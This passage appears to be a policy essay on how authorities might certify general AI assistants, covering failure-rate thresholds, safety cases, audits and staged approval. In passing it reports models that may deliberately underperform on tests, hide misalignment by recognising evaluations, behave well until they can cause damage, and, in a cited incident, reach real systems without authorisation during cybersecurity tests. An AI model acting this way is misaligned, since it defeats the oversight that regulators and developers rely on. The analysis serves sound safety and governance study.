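Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with a camera system that brakes when it detects a pedestrian. They adopt aviation's threshold of 10^-9 failures per hour and divide it among causes such as glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. They weight each cause's failure probability by how often drivers encounter it. For instance, if glare is present 1 percent of the time and is allowed 3 × 10^-10 failures per hour overall, the system may fail up to 3 × 10^-8 times per hour during glare.

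However, the test measures failures per image, and Levy and Perl compare the result directly with a threshold per hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. If one misread image were enough to cause a failure, the threshold would be about 10^-14 per image. A real system might brake too late only after missing a pedestrian in several consecutive images, which would allow a higher rate per image. But a network that misses someone in one image will probably miss the same person in the next, so converting between the two rates requires knowing how such errors cluster.

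The required sample is impractically large even at 10^-9. By the earlier calculation, Hoeffding's inequality requires 2.3 × 10^18 tests for 99 percent confidence, and here each test is a separate photograph with its own thousand altered copies. At a million photographs a second, the tests would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl describe calculating the sample size in advance as an advantage, but they do not give the figure. Their example also contains no test results, and they call it a proof of concept and say that a full validation would need a real system.

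The paper acknowledges many other limits. RoMA and gRoMA are research tools that industry has not adopted. Random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, which could lead the authority to certify an unsafe system. The authority may also choose an input domain that does not reflect the real hazards, and text is harder to handle than images. The paper also lists the governance of general-purpose models as a problem it does not solve. The general assistant would be a particularly poor fit for these tools because it writes free text instead of choosing from a short list of labels with confidence scores.

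The first stage does not depend on the second, so an authority could publish a threshold and a domain, then use ordinary random testing with the zero-failure bound. For short queries and a threshold of 10^-6, this takes about 3 million tests. An independent tester could repeat the tests without seeing the model's weights. A company could not change the definition of success after seeing its results.

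### Capability thresholds

Leading AI developers have mostly used capability thresholds, rather than failure rates, to decide whether a model is safe enough. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises to add safeguards or stop. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon until its safeguards are strong enough to prevent this.

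*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the published policies of 12 developers. None expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, or documented how it had decided what was acceptable. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no acceptable probability for it. No company set a measurable limit for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. The study assessed written commitments, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse.

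Some capability thresholds are fairly precise. A model would cross one of OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement if it made an improvement equivalent to a full new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months. Other thresholds used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining how much help is meaningful.

The best argument for capability thresholds is that developers can test them. A few hundred tasks may be enough to show whether a model can plan a cyberattack, but nobody can run enough realistic trials to measure how often it would contribute to a disaster. Developers also don't need to estimate how often a model would use an ability it lacks. This argument depends on testers bringing out the model's full ability, which is harder if the model deliberately underperforms.

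Ziosi and colleagues object that capability is only a proxy for risk. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to make a dangerous pathogen with the assistant's help, the assistant decisively helps 1 percent of them, and one in 1,000 of those succeeds. The expected number of disasters is 0.01 a year. If ten times as many people try, the risk rises tenfold, although the model's ability is unchanged. Yet Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 policies had little or nothing about tracking such changes in the outside world.

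### Marginal risk

Some developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds over some baseline. This makes sense when the harm would probably happen anyway. If anyone can find a recipe in a library, an assistant that refuses to give it prevents little harm. A related principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones.

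For AI, the result depends heavily on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues list several baselines in use, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. A moving baseline can hide a large increase in risk. If each new model is allowed to be 10 percent riskier than the last, ten successive models could all pass even though the tenth was 2.6 times as risky as the original.

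Competitors' models are an especially weak baseline. If two companies release equally dangerous models, each can argue that it adds little risk because the other's model is already available, even though the two companies together created all of the added risk. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies contained clauses that used this kind of baseline. Anthropic stated in its policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection. A fixed baseline, such as the risk before general-purpose assistants became available, would avoid this problem but would become harder to estimate as the world changed.

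### Whether general-purpose models need a number

A company that sets no explicit risk tolerance still decides how much risk to accept, because it decides when to stop adding safeguards. Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders find it hard to examine a decision made this way, and that an explicit tolerance would also reveal when a company weakens its standards. Levy and Perl add that a test can be passed or failed only if someone has set the threshold beforehand.

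Setting an acceptable failure rate also faces serious objections. Some harms, such as damage to fundamental rights, are hard to express as a probability and a severity. AI is entering work that used to depend on human instinct, such as emergency response, and Levy and Perl accept that such work has no agreed failure rate and no accident record from which to derive one. And a threshold that nobody can verify may give false reassurance. For example, a certificate for 10^-9 based on 1,000 scores and a bell curve would look more rigorous than admitting that nobody knows the rate.

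These objections are much stronger for disasters than for more frequent failures. An authority could set a numerical threshold for serious failures in short queries, where millions of tests are feasible, and use design rules for disasters. One such rule, based on the aviation principle about single failures, could be that no mistake by the model alone should be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the mistake seems. An agent that controls dangerous equipment would then need an independent safeguard, even if the agent had never failed in a test.

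A company should not set the acceptable failure rate for its own system alone, because it receives much of the benefit of a release while other people bear much of the risk. Levy and Perl want public deliberation to settle acceptable failure rates, and standards bodies such as ISO to turn them into technical requirements. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals for panels that include members of the public. In the policies that Stelling and colleagues examined, companies made almost no commitments to seek outside advice on how much risk to accept.

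Few members of the public could say whether a failure rate of 10^-6 or 10^-7 is acceptable, but a panel could discuss how many serious injuries a year would be tolerable in return for the assistant's benefits. Suppose the panel settled on 100, and that each serious failure causes one injury. θ would then be about 3 × 10^-7 at a million uses a day and about 3 × 10^-10 at a billion. If θ stayed at 3 × 10^-7 while use grew to a billion a day, the assistant could meet it and still cause about 100,000 injuries a year. Aviation's limit per flight hour likewise allows more expected accidents as flying increases. The authority therefore has to decide whether to limit the risk of each use or the total harm, and a limit on total harm would require a stricter θ as use grows.

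## How regulators sign off while uncertainty remains

Once an authority has set a threshold and seen the test results, an official must approve or refuse the assistant, usually without knowing whether its failure probability p is low enough. A wrong approval exposes users to serious failures, while a wrong refusal deprives people of sound advice about, for example, a medicine or a tenancy. Nobody can identify the people harmed by a wrong refusal afterwards, and few will blame the official. Under the earlier rule, an official who considers a wrong approval 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal should approve only when more than 95 percent confident that the assistant meets its requirement.

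An official who is 90 percent confident that an assistant is safe could order a trial at 1 percent of the planned use. Suppose the trial would expose nine out of ten unsafe assistants and would never fail a safe one. By Bayes' theorem, a pass would raise the official's confidence to 98.9 percent, which is enough to approve the assistant. If the trial would expose only one unsafe assistant in ten, a pass would raise confidence to just 90.9 percent, and the official should still refuse. The small scale doesn't lower the standard by itself, since it cuts the possible harm and benefit in the same proportion, so the trial is worth running only if it can provide evidence about whether the assistant is safe.

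### What current rules ask for

Under Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, must reduce the risks until what remains is acceptable. The Act sets no numerical threshold, and the provider judges what is acceptable as part of its own risk management. For most high-risk uses, the provider checks its own compliance with the Act. Outside assessors called notified bodies check and certify compliance for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside certification, such as lifts. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

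The general assistant would mainly fall under separate rules for general-purpose models, which don't require approval before release. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of such models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). In practice, companies show compliance by signing a voluntary code. Signatories are expected to justify their criteria for accepting a risk, but they choose those criteria themselves.

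Martino Lena objects that this hides value judgments inside technical documents. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities, the model sometimes refused the task. OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task if willing. This may overstate the model's abilities, but it avoids missing a dangerous one. Lena finds the choice defensible and wants the Commission to publish a list of the points where such choices arise, so that every company has to explain its own. Outsiders could then compare companies even if the Commission set no standard.

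American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027 to large developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

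*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench methods that don't work, but that waiting for better evidence leaves the public exposed. It defends California's SB 53 as a response to this dilemma. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. It is partly meant to collect the evidence that a stricter law would need.

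Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 and agreed on its first deadlines in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

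| Rule | Applies from | What anyone signs off |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | The provider, or sometimes a notified body, declares that the system meets the Act's requirements |
| EU, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Nothing before release |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Nothing; the developer publishes its own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Nothing; the developer publishes its own framework |
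| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | An auditor reports on the developer once a year |
| US accord | December 2026, voluntary | An auditor, with no fixed date for finishing |

Only the EU's high-risk rules lead to a signed statement about a particular system. That statement covers legal requirements, most of them about how the provider designed, documented and tested the system, and does not certify that the system is safe. Compliance with the other rules shows at most that a company wrote down a process and followed it.

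### What an auditor can check

The new schemes depend on auditors, but Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of an AI company. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 such companies, told Krywko that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He also wants an audit team to have an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can judge that role's work.

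Close access can weaken an auditor's independence. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. Chiodo expects such evaluators to make friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise them. Models may also respond differently to these evaluators. Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory, Transluce, varied the apparent identity of the user and found that models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company, though the average effect was small.

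In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. An accountant can check whether a company's cash matches its books, but "our monitoring is effective" does not specify what the monitoring should catch, or how often. Cotra proposes that outside investigators generate new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the conclusions and the investigators.

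The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that even skilled assessors find it hard to build tests that reliably measure what they intend to. An annual audit may therefore reliably detect that a company skipped a promised test but often miss that the test was the wrong one.

### Safety cases

A safety case addresses this weakness by making the company explain why its evidence supports its conclusion. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the assistant's payment feature, the main claim might be that it will not cause a user serious financial loss. To support that, the company would claim that it has identified the ways such a loss could happen, that a monitor blocks large payments, that many small payments cannot add up to a large loss, and that the assistant cannot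 bypass the monitor. Each claim would need its own evidence, and a reviewer could challenge any of them.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers in that industry and others start the safety case when they start the design, and revise it until the system goes out of service. Early versions can change the design, because an engineer who cannot argue that a valve is safe can still choose another one.

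According to Feakins and colleagues, AI developers mostly write the safety case after training the model, to justify releasing it. Developers then tend to argue that testers looked for dangerous behaviour and did not find it. Feakins and colleagues compare this to calling an aircraft safe because it did not crash in testing, when its safety should come from decisions made throughout its design. They warn of "paper safety", in which the case becomes a formality that confirms a decision already made. They also find gaps in the arguments. One published template claims that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but includes no argument linking the evidence to that claim. A model's failure on a set of hacking tasks supports such a claim only if someone can argue that real attacks are at least as hard as those tasks and that the testers brought out the model's full ability.

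Some of this criticism is hard for the developer of a general model to meet, because the developer does not know most of the settings where people will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a process in which engineers first define the system's surroundings and purpose, then list the hazards, and only then write safety requirements. They think the steps most likely to fail include the hazard analysis and the check that the requirements cover every hazard. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the manufacturer had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the companies building products on a general model must carry out the early steps, and that the model's developer should ask which general claims would help those companies most.

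Such a division of work depends on developers sharing their arguments. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional robot maker that wanted to use an AI coding agent. The company would have benefited from a safety case for the underlying model, but developers do not currently give customers these.

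Barrett and colleagues also worry about cases written by AI. A good case used to show that its writers understood the system, but AI can now produce a coherent one that nobody understands, and officials under time pressure may not notice. Barrett and colleagues propose that the person who decides should sign a statement of what they understand, what they don't, and whether those gaps matter. Assessors would test whether that person can explain the case, challenge it, predict what the system would do, and revise the argument when the facts change. Barrett and colleagues have devised such tests but not yet tried them on a real decision-maker. The proposal suits certification because a signature is supposed to mean that somebody takes responsibility.

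### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An instructive recent attempt to judge such an argument concerned Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses catastrophic risks, including the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Its argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder kinds. If severe misalignment did exist, the report considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent the harm, so the argument depends heavily on the first two of these claims.

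The claim about severe misalignment rests on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the details of how Anthropic trained these models, and its alignment tests. Each makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and together they are meant to make it very unlikely. This works only if they are fairly independent. Suppose an assessor starts at even odds and each kind of evidence cuts the odds of misalignment to a third. Four independent kinds reduce the chance to 1 in 82. If all four could fail for the same reason, such as models hiding their behaviour from every kind of test, they count for little more than one, and the chance stays near 1 in 4. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

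In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They relied much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

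An official could reasonably let such models stay in use for a short time based on this review. Suppose that a catastrophe requires a misaligned model (a 10 percent chance), the ability to cause a catastrophe (0.1 percent) and a failure of the safeguards (50 percent). Multiplying these gives a risk of 5 in 100,000. If the next model has a 50 percent chance of having the ability, the risk rises to 2.5 percent, even though its alignment and the safeguards are as good as before. An approval that rests on limited capability should therefore end when the capability changes, and by then the company needs better evidence about alignment and the safeguards.

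The review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR had much more access, and so learned more, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned how far AI was speeding up the company's research. But readers could check less of what METR relied on, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say what kinds of evidence were missing.

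Other reviews also distinguished a conclusion from the evidence for it. In a May 2026 review, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from an earlier Anthropic model automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's report did not show this. A staff survey was too small to be very informative, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but agreed because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found the catastrophic risk low, but thought that the July models might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

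A public certificate would have to distinguish the assessor's belief that the risk is low from a finding that the company has shown it to be low. The belief can rest on anything the assessor knows, but the finding encourages others to rely on the company's methods next time.

The timing of assessments also matters. METR published its view of the July models in October. METR's June 2026 progress report argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising for misalignment than assessments of one model at its public release. An authority that acts only at release would miss the months in which a company may already be using the model internally. Anthropic's own report treats internal use as the more likely route to a catastrophe.

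### Approval in stages

When evidence before release is weak, an authority can approve a small amount of use, watch what happens and then approve more. A system that has run without failure for t0 uses has a chance of about t0/(t + t0) of surviving t more, by the result derived earlier. Doubling total use after a clean record therefore carries a 50 percent chance of at least one failure, and increasing it by 10 percent carries a 9 percent chance.

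Suppose the assistant completes its first month, 30 million uses, without a serious failure. If it then goes straight to a billion uses a day, the chance of no serious failure on the first day is 3 percent. If the authority instead limits each day's use to 10 percent of the total so far, daily use starts at 3 million and can reach a billion after about two months.

Expanding use in small steps limits the number of people a fault harms before anyone can stop it. If p is 10^-6 and the company needs a week to notice and repair a fault, the fault causes seven failures at a million uses a day and 7,000 at a billion. But small steps do not improve the chance of getting through the whole expansion. Seven steps of 10 percent nearly double the total use, and the chance of getting through all seven is (1/1.1)^7, or 51 percent, about the same as for doubling it at once.

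The 50 percent figure comes from a prior that leaves out any evidence of good design. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation*, studied how an assessor who already has some confidence in a self-driving car can extend the car's use step by step. They found the practice sound in the right circumstances and worked out how much confidence it can justify.

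The probability of perfection shows how earlier confidence can help. Let q be the assessor's credence that the system has no fault of the relevant kind, and let x be the chance that a system with such a fault would have survived its use so far. After a clean record, the chance of surviving as much use again is

[q + (1 − q)x²] / [q + (1 − q)x].

If x is near zero, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed already. If x is near one, even a faulty system will probably survive the next stage. The chance of surviving is therefore lowest when x is somewhere in between. With q at 50 percent, the minimum is 83 percent, when x is about 0.41. The assessor can expect at least that chance of a clean stage without knowing anything about the failure rate of a faulty system. With q at 90 percent, the minimum is 97 percent. With q at 10 percent, it is 48 percent, which is no better than the simpler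 formula gives.

Testers have already seen the assistant fail in some ways, so q can apply only to kinds of failure that nobody has seen. The next stage must also resemble the last, which is a doubtful assumption for a product that spreads from enthusiasts to schools and hospitals and attracts more attackers as it becomes popular.

Staging does not work when a single failure would be a catastrophe. The authority might accept a 9 percent chance of one minor burn, but not of an epidemic. To keep the chance of a disaster in the next stage below one in a million, it could let total use grow by only a millionth. After a year without failures at a million uses a day, that would permit 365 more uses. The first failure would also come too late to serve as a warning.

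A regulator can watch for near misses. If a disaster requires both a dangerous attempt by an AI system and the failure of an independent safeguard, blocked attempts will appear long before a disaster does. For example, if the safeguard stops 999 out of 1,000 attempts, the regulator would expect about a thousand recorded attempts for each disaster, and could stop expanding the system's use after the first few. But this fails if the same cause produces the attempt and disables the safeguard, or if the system behaves well until it has the opportunity to do serious damage.

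### Other conditions an authority can attach

A narrow scope works best when software enforces it. An authority could approve the assistant for conversation but not for payments, and the company could leave out the payment tool. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar practice in nuclear plants, where protection systems keep pressure and temperature within limits that engineers understand, even if nobody can model everything that happens in the core. They also note that trained operators control many critical systems. An authority could likewise approve some uses of the assistant only for professionals such as pharmacists, who are more likely to recognise a wrong dose. Telling the public in the terms of service not to ask about doses would achieve much less.

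Monitoring and incident reports alert the authority to faults that testing missed, but only if the company finds them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 records of such tests. The search missed some tests that also had internet access, and one of those contained a fourth incident, from January, which came to light in August or later. A reporting deadline of 72 hours or 15 days is of little use when the company takes more than half a year to discover the incident.

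Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude, the company's own model, which found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four is limited evidence that the search would catch other such incidents, because a search that finds only 47 percent of them still has a 5 percent chance of finding all four. The company had also seen those four before it designed the wider search.

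An expiry date forces the company to present new evidence, and retesting after updates ensures that the evidence concerns the system people are using. By the earlier estimates for a threshold of 10^-6, a test takes under half an hour for short queries and 300 days for day-long tasks. An authority could require a new short-query test after every update. For day-long tasks, it would have to limit how often the company changes the model or accept weaker evidence about each version.

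The power to withdraw approval is useful only if the model can then be taken out of use. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, though a hospital that relies on it may need notice and a replacement. If the company publishes the model's weights, nobody can stage the release or recall it later, so the authority should require as much confidence beforehand as it would for any irreversible decision.

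Liability gives a company a reason to act on what it knows, even if the authority never learns it. The incentive weakens when the possible harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected payment is at most $100 million. It would have a financial reason to reject a safeguard that costs $200 million a year, even one that removes the whole risk. Compulsory insurance helps with losses that insurers can cover, and an insurer may insist on tests and inspections before it sells a policy. But an insurer needs an estimate of the failure rate to set a price, and for disasters that have never happened, it knows no more than the authority. It will also cap what it pays for such disasters.

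### The human driver as a standard

Regulators can compare self-driving cars with human drivers, who do the same job and make measurable mistakes, but authorities for general AI lack such a comparison. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which approved vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The comparison is easy to explain to the public and allows for some crashes.

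A careful and competent driver is safer than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A car could therefore have fewer crashes per mile than the human average and still fall short of the standard of a careful and competent driver. A company can't show that its car meets this standard by test driving before approval, because even a comparison with the average death rate would take 275 million miles without a death, according to RAND's calculation. Regulators can ask the more manageable question of whether a competent driver would have avoided a particular collision. Engineers can answer it in simulation for thousands of situations, but only those that somebody has thought to include.

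A self-driving system can have a better overall crash record than human drivers and still make mistakes that a competent driver would not. Waymo's cars, for example, repeatedly passed stopped school buses. Even if they had far fewer crashes than human drivers overall, each of those violations would fall below the standard of a competent driver. Regulators have to decide whether a better average can excuse such mistakes, and the answer may depend on whether the company can correct them quickly.

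California also approves driverless cars in stages. Its motor vehicle department issues separate permits for tests with a safety driver, tests without one and commercial service. In October 2023 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian along the road, and it accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. The case shows that an authority can stop a service within weeks of an accident. But the department relied partly on Cruise's own recordings to learn what had happened, so its ability to act depended on Cruise showing them in full.

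The nearest equivalent for the assistant would be to compare its answers about medicines with a pharmacist's. This would be useful for individual tasks, but it wouldn't account for how an AI model's errors are connected. Suppose pharmacists give dangerous advice in one answer out of 10,000 and the assistant in one out of 20,000. If 10,000 people ask about the same medicine, pharmacists will mislead about one of them. If the assistant is wrong about that medicine, it may mislead all 10,000, even though its average error rate is lower. An authority also has no human safety record to use for some of what the assistant does, such as answering anonymous chemistry questions from millions of people, because no human does the same thing.

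### Four positions on signing off

Levy and Perl propose certifying systems against a published maximum failure rate. This gives companies a clear target and makes it harder for officials to yield to pressure, since a system that exceeds the maximum fails certification. But the approach suits frequent failures in short tasks much better than disasters, whose rates nobody can verify.

Others would approve systems conditionally and learn from their use. Singer and colleagues defend California's law on similar grounds, although the law requires no approval. Real use reveals faults that no tester would think of, and if the authority refused every system until the evidence was complete, it would never collect that evidence. But the public bears the risk while the authority learns. The approach also assumes that the authority will act when it finds serious faults, even if millions of people depend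 on the product and its maker is one of the largest companies in the country.

Those who would refuse to sign off until assurance improves place the burden of proof on the company. METR's reviewers did not call for the models' withdrawal, but their finding that Anthropic could not confidently rule out misalignment supports this position once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic once accepted a version of this position. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complains that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance, whatever its rivals did. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also argues that Anthropic can raise industry standards far more effectively if it stays among the leaders. That argument has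 some force for a company acting alone, because its rivals would continue, but much less for an authority whose refusal would bind all of them, though only within its own territory.

The remaining option is to allow release without approval and let the courts deal with any harm. Companies usually know more about their systems than officials do, and the threat of paying damages makes them use that knowledge without waiting for a regulator to agree on a test. This is reasonable for a wrong train time or a botched booking. For serious injuries, it works only if victims can prove what caused them, which is difficult when an assistant gives a different answer each time and only the company holds the records. A regulator that relied on liability would therefore still have to require companies to keep those records and hand them over.
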